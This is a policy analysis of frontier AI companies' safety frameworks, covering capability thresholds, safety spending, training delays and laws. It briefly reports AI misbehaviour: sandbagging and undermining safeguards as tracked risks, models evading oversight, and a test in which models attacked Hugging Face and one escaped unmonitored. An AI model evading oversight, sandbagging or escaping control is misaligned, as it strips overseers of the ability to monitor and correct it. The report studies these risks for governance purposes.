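OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build their frameworks around capability thresholds, and none of the companies gives a probability for any listed risk. This means they don't have to forecast attacks that have never happened, but it also means a finance director has even less information than a British Treasury official.

### What gets onto the lists

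The three "Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that nobody knows how to measure therefore can't be a Tracked Category, however severe it might be.

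OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts some of what people mean by loss of control in a second group of risks, which the company is still learning to evaluate. This group includes autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). British officials, by contrast, score terrorism even though nobody can measure it very well.

OpenAI also took persuasion off the list in that revision, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It now handles the danger by restricting how people may use its products, including for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

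Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It includes a threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. One threshold in that tier covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control.

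The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, none for cyberattacks. This is surprising because Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it deals with other risks elsewhere, so a risk's absence from the policy doesn't show that the company ignores it.

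Meta's 2025 framework is the most similar of the four to a national risk register. The company described specific disasters, such as people with little skill obtaining known biological weapons, and asked whether a model would make any of them possible, but it did not say how likely each one was.

| Company | Risks with thresholds | What crossing a threshold requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
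| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Stronger safeguards and published risk analysis; delay only in certain circumstances |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Review of the remaining risk before release; a safety case at the higher tier; a recommended level of security |
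| Meta (2025) | Cyber; chemical and biological | High: no release. Critical: stop development |

A safety case is a written argument that a company has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. If a Google model crosses the cyber threshold, Google has to approve the safety case before releasing the model to the public. It can use the model internally or train it further before then, but it has to protect the model from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

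Google DeepMind openly weighs the benefits of stronger security against its drawbacks, although it publishes no figures for either. It recommends its strongest security for a model that could replace a whole team of AI researchers. It recommends less for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, because defenders could adapt and stronger security would slow innovation.

Google DeepMind can also accept weaker safeguards if a rival has already released an equally capable model with fewer protections, since its own release would add little danger. OpenAI has a similar provision. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, they can all lower their safeguards to the level of the least careful company.

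METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight policies, including those of the four companies in the table, but found none in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. The version of the paper used here appears to predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

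### OpenAI's cyber category

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-protected target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, particularly for cyber. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the higher level, Critical.

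In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under the High rating. The company had no definite proof that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. Because of the rating, OpenAI added safety training, automated monitoring of the model's use, and vetting of users who wanted its more advanced cyber abilities.

The Critical threshold is much more demanding. OpenAI says a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, which it had not yet released.

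In response, OpenAI had paused a significant number of research tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard, and its largest planned training run of that kind was on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One strength of the method is that the company responded before it was certain, as it had in February.

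On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. The Critical rating delayed some work and changed who could use which parts of the model, but did not prevent its release.

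OpenAI's earlier rule, in the 2023 test version of its framework, might have been stricter. It allowed further development only of models rated High or below after safeguards. Astra's rating describes what it can do before safeguards, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it complied with the old rule too. But under the old rule, an outsider could simply ask whether the remaining risk was still Critical.

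The first Critical rating came less than seven months after the first High release. OpenAI had published the thresholds almost sixteen months before it had to apply the Critical one to Astra, but it was still working out part of its response. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. National planners can sometimes postpone writing a requirement because hazards such as floods don't become more dangerous every few months, as AI models can.

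The thresholds also missed the summer's main incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, so the models that carried out the attack were below the Critical threshold. The attack happened during a test, before any decision about releasing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

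OpenAI has since tried to close that gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. These checks apply however OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities, so they depend less on choosing the right threshold.

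### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred specialists.

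For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards, which include programs that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the blocks, and protection against theft. For CB-2, it would extend these safeguards to more uses of the model. It recommends that the whole industry do more at CB-2, with security strong enough to stop very capable attackers, but doesn't promise to do so alone.

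The distance between the two thresholds became important in June 2026, when Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. The two judgments are consistent under the current wording, because a model can greatly help a weapons team without replacing its best scientist.

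Anthropic had revised that wording two weeks earlier. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change to better track the threat it is concerned about, and the new definition is fairly precise. Still, the company rewrote the threshold shortly before announcing which side of it a new model was on. The UK government also changes its scoring method, but the department that scores flood risk doesn't earn revenue from floods, whereas Anthropic earns revenue from the models it assesses.

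### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised not to train models without adequate safeguards. It dropped this unconditional pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

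Anthropic argues that one company pausing may make things worse, because the danger to the world depends on every developer. The others would continue, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careful company adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and two careless ones add three points each. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from seven points to six, unless its customers and staff move to the other two and make them more dangerous. The pause does net harm only if the careless companies' combined risk rises by more than one point. Nobody has a good estimate of how much rivals' risk would rise, and a company that would lose money by pausing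 has an interest in believing the increase would be large.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November it postponed training its next model.

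Critics disagree about how much the change matters. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI writes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It welcomes the new public risk reports and safety goals, though both rely heavily on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

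According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, argues that Anthropic behaves like its competitors. He cites the loss of the unilateral commitment, the company's huge purchases of computing power and its use of AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly counterexamples, including the delay of Mythos and strict filtering of biological requests. Amodei's examples are evidence of restraint, but Calvin's objection is about what the company has to do when restraint becomes much more expensive.

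A test of the new policy may already have begun. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before selling shares to the public. Techkoll's account is machine-written and does not make clear which threshold was involved.

Automated research is a plausible candidate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. But since July, Anthropic has not counted cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so a model could be improving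 twice as fast as it would without AI's help and still be below the threshold.

### Comparison with a national register

A capability threshold measures what a model can do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on who can use the model and how well its potential targets are protected. Suppose a company gives one High-rated model to a thousand vetted researchers and another to 500 million members of the public. Both models have the same rating, but somebody is presumably much more likely to misuse the second. Similarly, if hospitals fixed the flaws in their software, an attack on them would be less likely to succeed, but the model's rating wouldn't change.

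To estimate a likelihood from a threshold, an official would also need to know how many people want to attack, how often they get past the safeguards, and how often the model's help determines whether they succeed. Anthropic's framework alone doesn't provide this information. Anthropic says its new risk reports quantify risk across its deployed models, so they could eventually provide some of it.

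The companies also lack a common scale for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's definition is closer to a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe from significant harm but doesn't give a number for either. A ministry with all three lists couldn't tell whether one company's biological threshold represented a bigger danger than another's cyber threshold.

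An AI company that writes a list of catastrophic risks also creates those risks. The advantage is that it can act on them directly. OpenAI can decline to release a model, whereas a government department can't prevent a hurricane. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. The disadvantage is that a company that admits a risk threshold has been crossed may have to delay a product it has spent a great deal of money on.

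Independent challenge of risk assessments therefore matters even more at a company than in a British department. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the company's risk policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. METR has been assessing Anthropic's models and practices since an agreement in October, and thezvi reports that METR questioned the method used in the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

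The frameworks also deal mostly with prevention. The main exception is Anthropic's promise to give policymakers recommendations on early detection and response for novel weapons, though others would have to pay for the detectors and vaccines.

### Money, staff and computing power

None of the three frameworks gives a budget, staff number or amount of computing power for any listed risk. The Anthropic official in charge of the company's policy must oversee the "allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't define "sufficient". The one headcount it specifies is the minimum of 200 employees who must receive the complete risk reports.

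Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that such specifics can become outdated as research advances. The right percentage may change, but without a stated figure, outsiders can't check whether the testing budget has kept up with the models.

Dated goals come closest to a planning requirement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a promise to build, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around the company's chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded, after comparing the system's results with those of the participants. A goal like this can be more useful than a spending target, because the company has to show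 that something works. However, Anthropic does not treat these public goals as binding, and it gave no cost for this one.

OpenAI has said roughly how much computing power one safeguard uses. Its new monitoring, which is compulsory for its most capable training runs, adds about 20% to the computation, or about a sixth of the new total. The amount grows with the size of the run. OpenAI introduced the requirement after the Hugging Face attack, so the figure can't have come from the published framework.

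Staffing is harder to follow. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The framework doesn't specify how many people should do this work, so outsiders have no number to compare with the remaining staff.

Companies spend money on these risks, but if a framework doesn't state what resources the safeguards need, nobody can calculate the funding gap.

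### What the law requires

OpenAI published a second list of risks in May, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote the framework partly to explain how it meets legal requirements, and linked it to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk tiers cover cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

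The European code requires its signatories to assess the same four risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from one of its lists, but thirteen months later its other list included manipulation and gave loss of control its own tier. A legal list is useful here because a company can't remove a risk from it by changing its own criteria.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign also agree to give the people responsible for these risks suitable staff, money and computing power. The code specifies no amounts, so a regulator would have to judge whether a company had provided enough.

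California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law's definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, if an AI model contributes in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. On the UK's scale, 51 deaths would score 3 for impact, or "moderate". An incident that meets SB 53's definition can also be far too small for Anthropic's voluntary list.

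Anthropic handles the difference by writing separate documents for legal requirements. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and sets no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. If he is right, the legal list is broader in one respect but weaker in another, so neither document fully shows what the company has to do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. These state laws may change. According to thezvi, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

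The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets no legal penalty for companies that break it.

The auditor is probably the most useful addition, particularly for companies that have relied on their own staff to check compliance. The accord may change less for Anthropic, which had already promised an outside review of its procedures about once a year. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests and held the required meetings, but would need a spending requirement to judge whether the company spent enough on a listed risk.

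## What AI companies spend on the risks they list

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026. This is probably the best public figure on what a large AI company spends on safety, but it doesn't show how much of that work addressed weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In 2023, OpenAI promised a much bigger share, and it later changed what the promise covered. Google DeepMind and Meta don't seem to have published a comparable figure.

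### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. The total covers only research and development, so it leaves out the computers that serve customers.

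News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to Infobae, safety projects received 12% of the research computing that AI agents directed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as the agents' share of all research computing, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6% and 12% went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That fits Infobae's version better, although monitoring sounds much narrower than safety projects.

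Turning the 6% into dollars requires some guesswork. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that paid for research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work cost about $600 million that quarter. If half of it paid for serving customers instead, safety work cost about $300 million.

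A share of computing also differs from a share of effort because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less computing than training a huge model. A researcher can spend months studying a finished model with a small fraction of the computing used to train it. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. The 6% is therefore compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

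### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

Those last three words made the promise much smaller than it sounded, because they tied it to the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 capacity would be only 0.7% of the total by 2026, and OpenAI could have kept its promise by devoting just that much to the problem.

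Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. In a Fortune article by Jeremy Kahn later that month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

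OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI then set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board. In July, a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the 20% pledge. Altman answered publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

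This commitment no longer depends on the computing OpenAI had in 2023, so it sounds bigger, but "safety efforts" can include much that the Superalignment team would never have done. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack takes up about a sixth of the computing in its most capable training runs. If the company counts that monitoring as safety, it fills most of the 20% in those runs before anyone does any research on controlling smarter systems. The monitoring may well be more valuable than the research, but it is a different kind of work.

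Ten months after OpenAI made the promise, the public learned from departing staff that it had probably not been kept. OpenAI had published no schedule and no definition of the work that counted, so outsiders could not have noticed earlier.

Making the promise early may not have been OpenAI's mistake. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model of an AI company and finds that the company loses little by fixing a constant share of compute for safety research before anyone knows how well the research will work. The exception is research that also makes models more capable, which a good deal of safety research does. The model can't show that 20% was the right share, and OpenAI never published a calculation behind it.

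### Staff and safety grades

Headcounts of safety staff are scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers only people concerned with long-term dangers, not staff who filter harmful content or investigate misuse.

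In 2026 Anthropic gave figures for staff it had moved to safety work, but no total. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had transferred dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If "dozens" means about 50, that is roughly 150 people. If each costs $1 million a year (an invented figure, though pay in the industry is very high), the transfers would cost $150 million a year, or about 0.4% of what Anthropic was spending on computing at its third-quarter rate.

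That comparison probably understates the size of the move. Experienced engineers are much harder to replace than one would guess from their salaries, and the teams they left will presumably progress more slowly. But some of the new work, such as better security against theft, also protects the company's most valuable property.

Safety indexes are easier to find than headcounts, but they don't measure how much a company spends. In its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, had outside experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The experts judged policies and practices from public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company that spent a lot on safety but published little about it could easily get a worse grade than one that spent little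 but published a lot.

Google DeepMind and Meta are particularly hard to assess because each belongs to a much larger business. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Google's AI spending is included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet. The research organisation Epoch AI describes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) how it estimates the computing that each large developer, including these two, uses for research and for running its models. These estimates would help establish the total needed to calculate safety's share, but the companies would still have to disclose how much of that computing went to safety.

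### Grants and credits

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged by far the most money. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to two areas: health and curing diseases, and what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical ways to keep power, medicine, finance and public services working as AI spreads through them. AI resilience is quite close to preparedness spending, and the Foundation lists it among its first three priority programmes.

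The OpenAI Foundation had paid out very little of this by the end of 2025. It gave about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, according to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026). Of the 2025 money, $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations, so little can have been left for AI resilience.

The same article reports $1 billion in approvals over eight months that seem to fall in 2026, with hundreds of millions already paid. It is an AI-written summary of public information and doesn't divide the $1 billion between health, resilience and other causes, so these totals should be treated with some caution. Even if they are right, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend its $25 billion at $1 billion a year.

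Some of the 2026 money is for other purposes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that work in community services, the arts and local journalism. A total of OpenAI's spending on catastrophic risk should exclude these grants.

The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A serious accident involving OpenAI's models would probably lower the value of those shares just when preparedness money was most needed. Covid-19 similarly cut off the airline charges that paid for Britain's ash-measuring aircraft.

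In September 2026, OpenAI the company separately committed $1 billion to organisations that defend water systems, electricity grids, local governments, small banks and open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the commitment is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants the recipients to use within six months. Like the credits for the British biosecurity lab, it presumably costs the company much less than its face value.

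The programme addresses a listed risk, and it could help a small water utility find and repair flaws it would otherwise miss. After attacks on American water systems earlier in the year, teams that received much less help tested and installed fixes while the systems kept running. But six months is a short time for organisations with few technical staff. If the credits run out before a utility has trained anyone to use the tools, it may have to start paying or go back to its old methods.

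thezvi reports that Amodei has also cited a gift of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund as one of Anthropic's costly decisions. If that means 5% of the whole company, the gift would have been worth about $65 billion at the end of November, when Anthropic's stock market value was around $1.3 trillion. The amount that counts as safety spending depends on what the fund buys.

### Delay as a cost

A company that holds back a model gives up revenue and some of its lead over competitors. Safety budgets don't include these losses, but in 2026 they may have been larger than any item in those budgets.

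| When (2026) | Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training, tests and other work in which its most capable models use tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
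| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's delays mostly followed accidents. When a company stops work to repair a failed safeguard, it is dealing with the last failure as well as protecting against the next one, so counting the whole delay as preparedness would overstate the company's effort. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because OpenAI halted a release after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The commercial loss may have been modest, since OpenAI had released a later model, Astra 6.2, by late November (thezvi, *AI #196*).

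Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and may extend the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He says no incident caused the decision. He considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

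The cost of delaying the next model by six weeks is hard to estimate. Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on computing in that time, but it can still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. The loss comes from having the model later. If the model would have added $10 billion a year to profits (an invented figure), the delay costs about $1.2 billion, plus whatever the company loses if customers go to a rival and stay there.

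Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added roughly $200 billion to its market value. This suggests investors didn't think the delay would be expensive, though other news may have contributed and investors can be wrong. If caution raises a company's value, a delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears, and other companies have more reason to copy it.

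How much a delay improves safety depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's model, a company can take computing for safety research from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Taking it from capability research delays dangerous capabilities, which gives safety research longer to catch up. But in his main calculation, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested plan that also slows capability research. If the starting chance is 25%, the same shift cuts it to 14%.

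Those percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured, so the comparison between the two options is more informative than the numbers. It suggests that moving staff and computing power to safety research could matter more than the delay. The model is less informative about preparations by governments and hospitals, which could also use the extra time, though six weeks is very short for buying supplies.

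### Safety work and product work

Comparing companies by the share of their spending that goes to safety can mislead, because that share can depend more on accounting than on safety work.

Much of the work is both safety research and product development. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models on human preferences partly as safety research, and the same method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. Suppose a company with a $10 billion budget spends $200 million on research used only for safety and $800 million on training that makes its models both safer and more useful. It can honestly report that safety receives 2%, 6% or 10% of the budget, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the shared work.

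*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict rule that would classify any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This would stop a company from relabelling its product research as safety work, but it would also remove some of the most useful safety research from the safety total.

An example of a company's accounts, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the share spent on safety depends on what is counted. Research that doesn't advance capabilities receives 4% of all the company's computing, or 6% of its research computing. Counting the programs that check customers' requests for misuse as well raises the safety share to 8% of all computing. A critic could therefore accurately quote 4%, and the company 8%.

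Growth in total spending also distorts the ratio. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If safety's share had, hypothetically, fallen from 20% to 1%, safety spending would still have risen from $87 million to about $400 million a year. Neither the share nor the amount would show whether safety work was keeping up with the models.

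Comparisons with future plans have the same problem. Critics of Anthropic cite its deals for $500 billion of computing, which make any safety budget look tiny, but the cost of a safeguard doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of chips a company buys. The cost of monitoring grows with the amount of work a model does, whereas a better test for biological knowledge can cost about the same however many customers the company has.

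### What the missing figures mean

The companies' defenders can fairly say that nobody has shown a funding gap, because outsiders lack the figures to calculate one for most of the listed risks. Anthropic, for example, could be spending too little on biological safeguards, or it could already be spending so much that more money wouldn't help.

But that defence depends on the companies' silence, and the superalignment episode suggests that silence can hide a shortfall. The silence also leaves governments unsure what to prepare for. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a biological weapon from an AI model. If safeguards stop 90% of them, 100 get through, and if safeguards stop 99.9%, one does. A health department would want very different supplies in the two cases, but it couldn't work out from the company's safety budget which to expect, so disclosing test results is more urgent than disclosing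 spending.

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some information secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the company's speed of development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

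That argument is good for research methods but weak for staff numbers, because knowing how many people work on biological safeguards would hardly help a rival train a better model. Detailed results on which safeguards fail are a harder case, because attackers could use them. Companies could give those results to governments in confidence, as the American stockpile's managers do with some details of what they hold.

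Publishing the figures would also be of limited use if nobody could check them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic argues for measuring computing because it is "among the most verifiable inputs". Dean and Larsen are less confident. They want companies to log every job, publish the totals about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Even with extra safeguards against cheating, they expect errors of about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could be larger than the safety research budget in their example.

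Auditors would also need enough access. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, says that companies have let outside evaluators in but, partly to protect intellectual property, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. The blogger also thinks a company could game a required risk report fairly easily.

Dean and Larsen therefore want the figures in financial disclosures, where a false statement has legal consequences. This has become easier for Anthropic, which already has to report to investors because its shares began trading in November. A useful first report would give the staff and computing assigned to each risk in Anthropic's own framework, with work shared between risks on a separate line.

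## How much a ranked risk should receive

Suppose a government has a budget of £100 million a year and two risks on its register. The first ranks near the top and costs the country £10 billion a year on average, but the best available measure would cut that cost by only half a percent, or £50 million. The second ranks lower and costs £1 billion a year, and better drains would cut that cost by 30%, or £300 million. If each measure uses the whole budget, the drains are six times better value, although they protect against the smaller danger.

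A risk's rank reflects the size of the danger, but its budget should depend on how much loss the next pound would avoid. These can differ a lot because some large dangers are hard to reduce, some already have good protection, and some already receive money from another organisation.

### Loss avoided per pound

The expected annual loss of a risk is its yearly probability multiplied by the loss it would cause:

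*E* = *p* × *L*

A measure is worth the amount by which it lowers that figure. If *p*′ and *L*′ are the probability and loss once the measure is in place, its yearly value is:

*V* = (*p* × *L*) − (*p*′ × *L*′)

Prevention mainly lowers the probability of a catastrophe (*p*), and preparedness mainly lowers the loss if one happens (*L*). If a measure removes a fraction *r* of the expected loss, its value is *r* × *p* × *L*. Dividing that value by the measure's yearly cost gives the expected loss avoided per pound.

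Existing protection reduces the value of further protection. Suppose safeguards already remove 90% of an expected loss of £1 billion a year. A new measure that removes half of what remains is worth £50 million a year, but it would have been worth £500 million had it come first. Similarly, if a water company would have bought a generator anyway, a public grant for the generator avoids no loss.

A government should keep spending on a risk until the next pound would avoid less than a pound of loss. If its budget is fixed, it should stop sooner, when the next pound would do more good elsewhere.

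### A pandemic in the United Kingdom

The UK government officially puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years, or about 1.0–5.6% a year. One available figure for the loss is £372 billion, which ICAEW's *NAO* (2021) gives as the estimated lifetime cost of the government's Covid-19 measures as of May 2021. The expected annual loss is then between £3.8 billion and £20.8 billion, so a measure that cut it by a tenth would be worth £0.4 billion to £2.1 billion a year.

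Every probability in that range gets the same likelihood score, even though the highest is more than five times the lowest. A finance ministry that knew only the score couldn't tell whether a £1 billion programme was worth the money.

The £372 billion covers only government measures, so it also leaves out most of the harm a pandemic does, including deaths, long illnesses, lost schooling and the uncompensated income losses of households and firms. Valuing each of the 840,000 deaths in the official scenario at an assumed £2 million adds £1.7 trillion for the deaths alone and raises the expected annual loss to between £21 billion and £115 billion. On the other hand, some of the £372 billion went from taxpayers to workers and businesses, so the country as a whole did not lose all of it.

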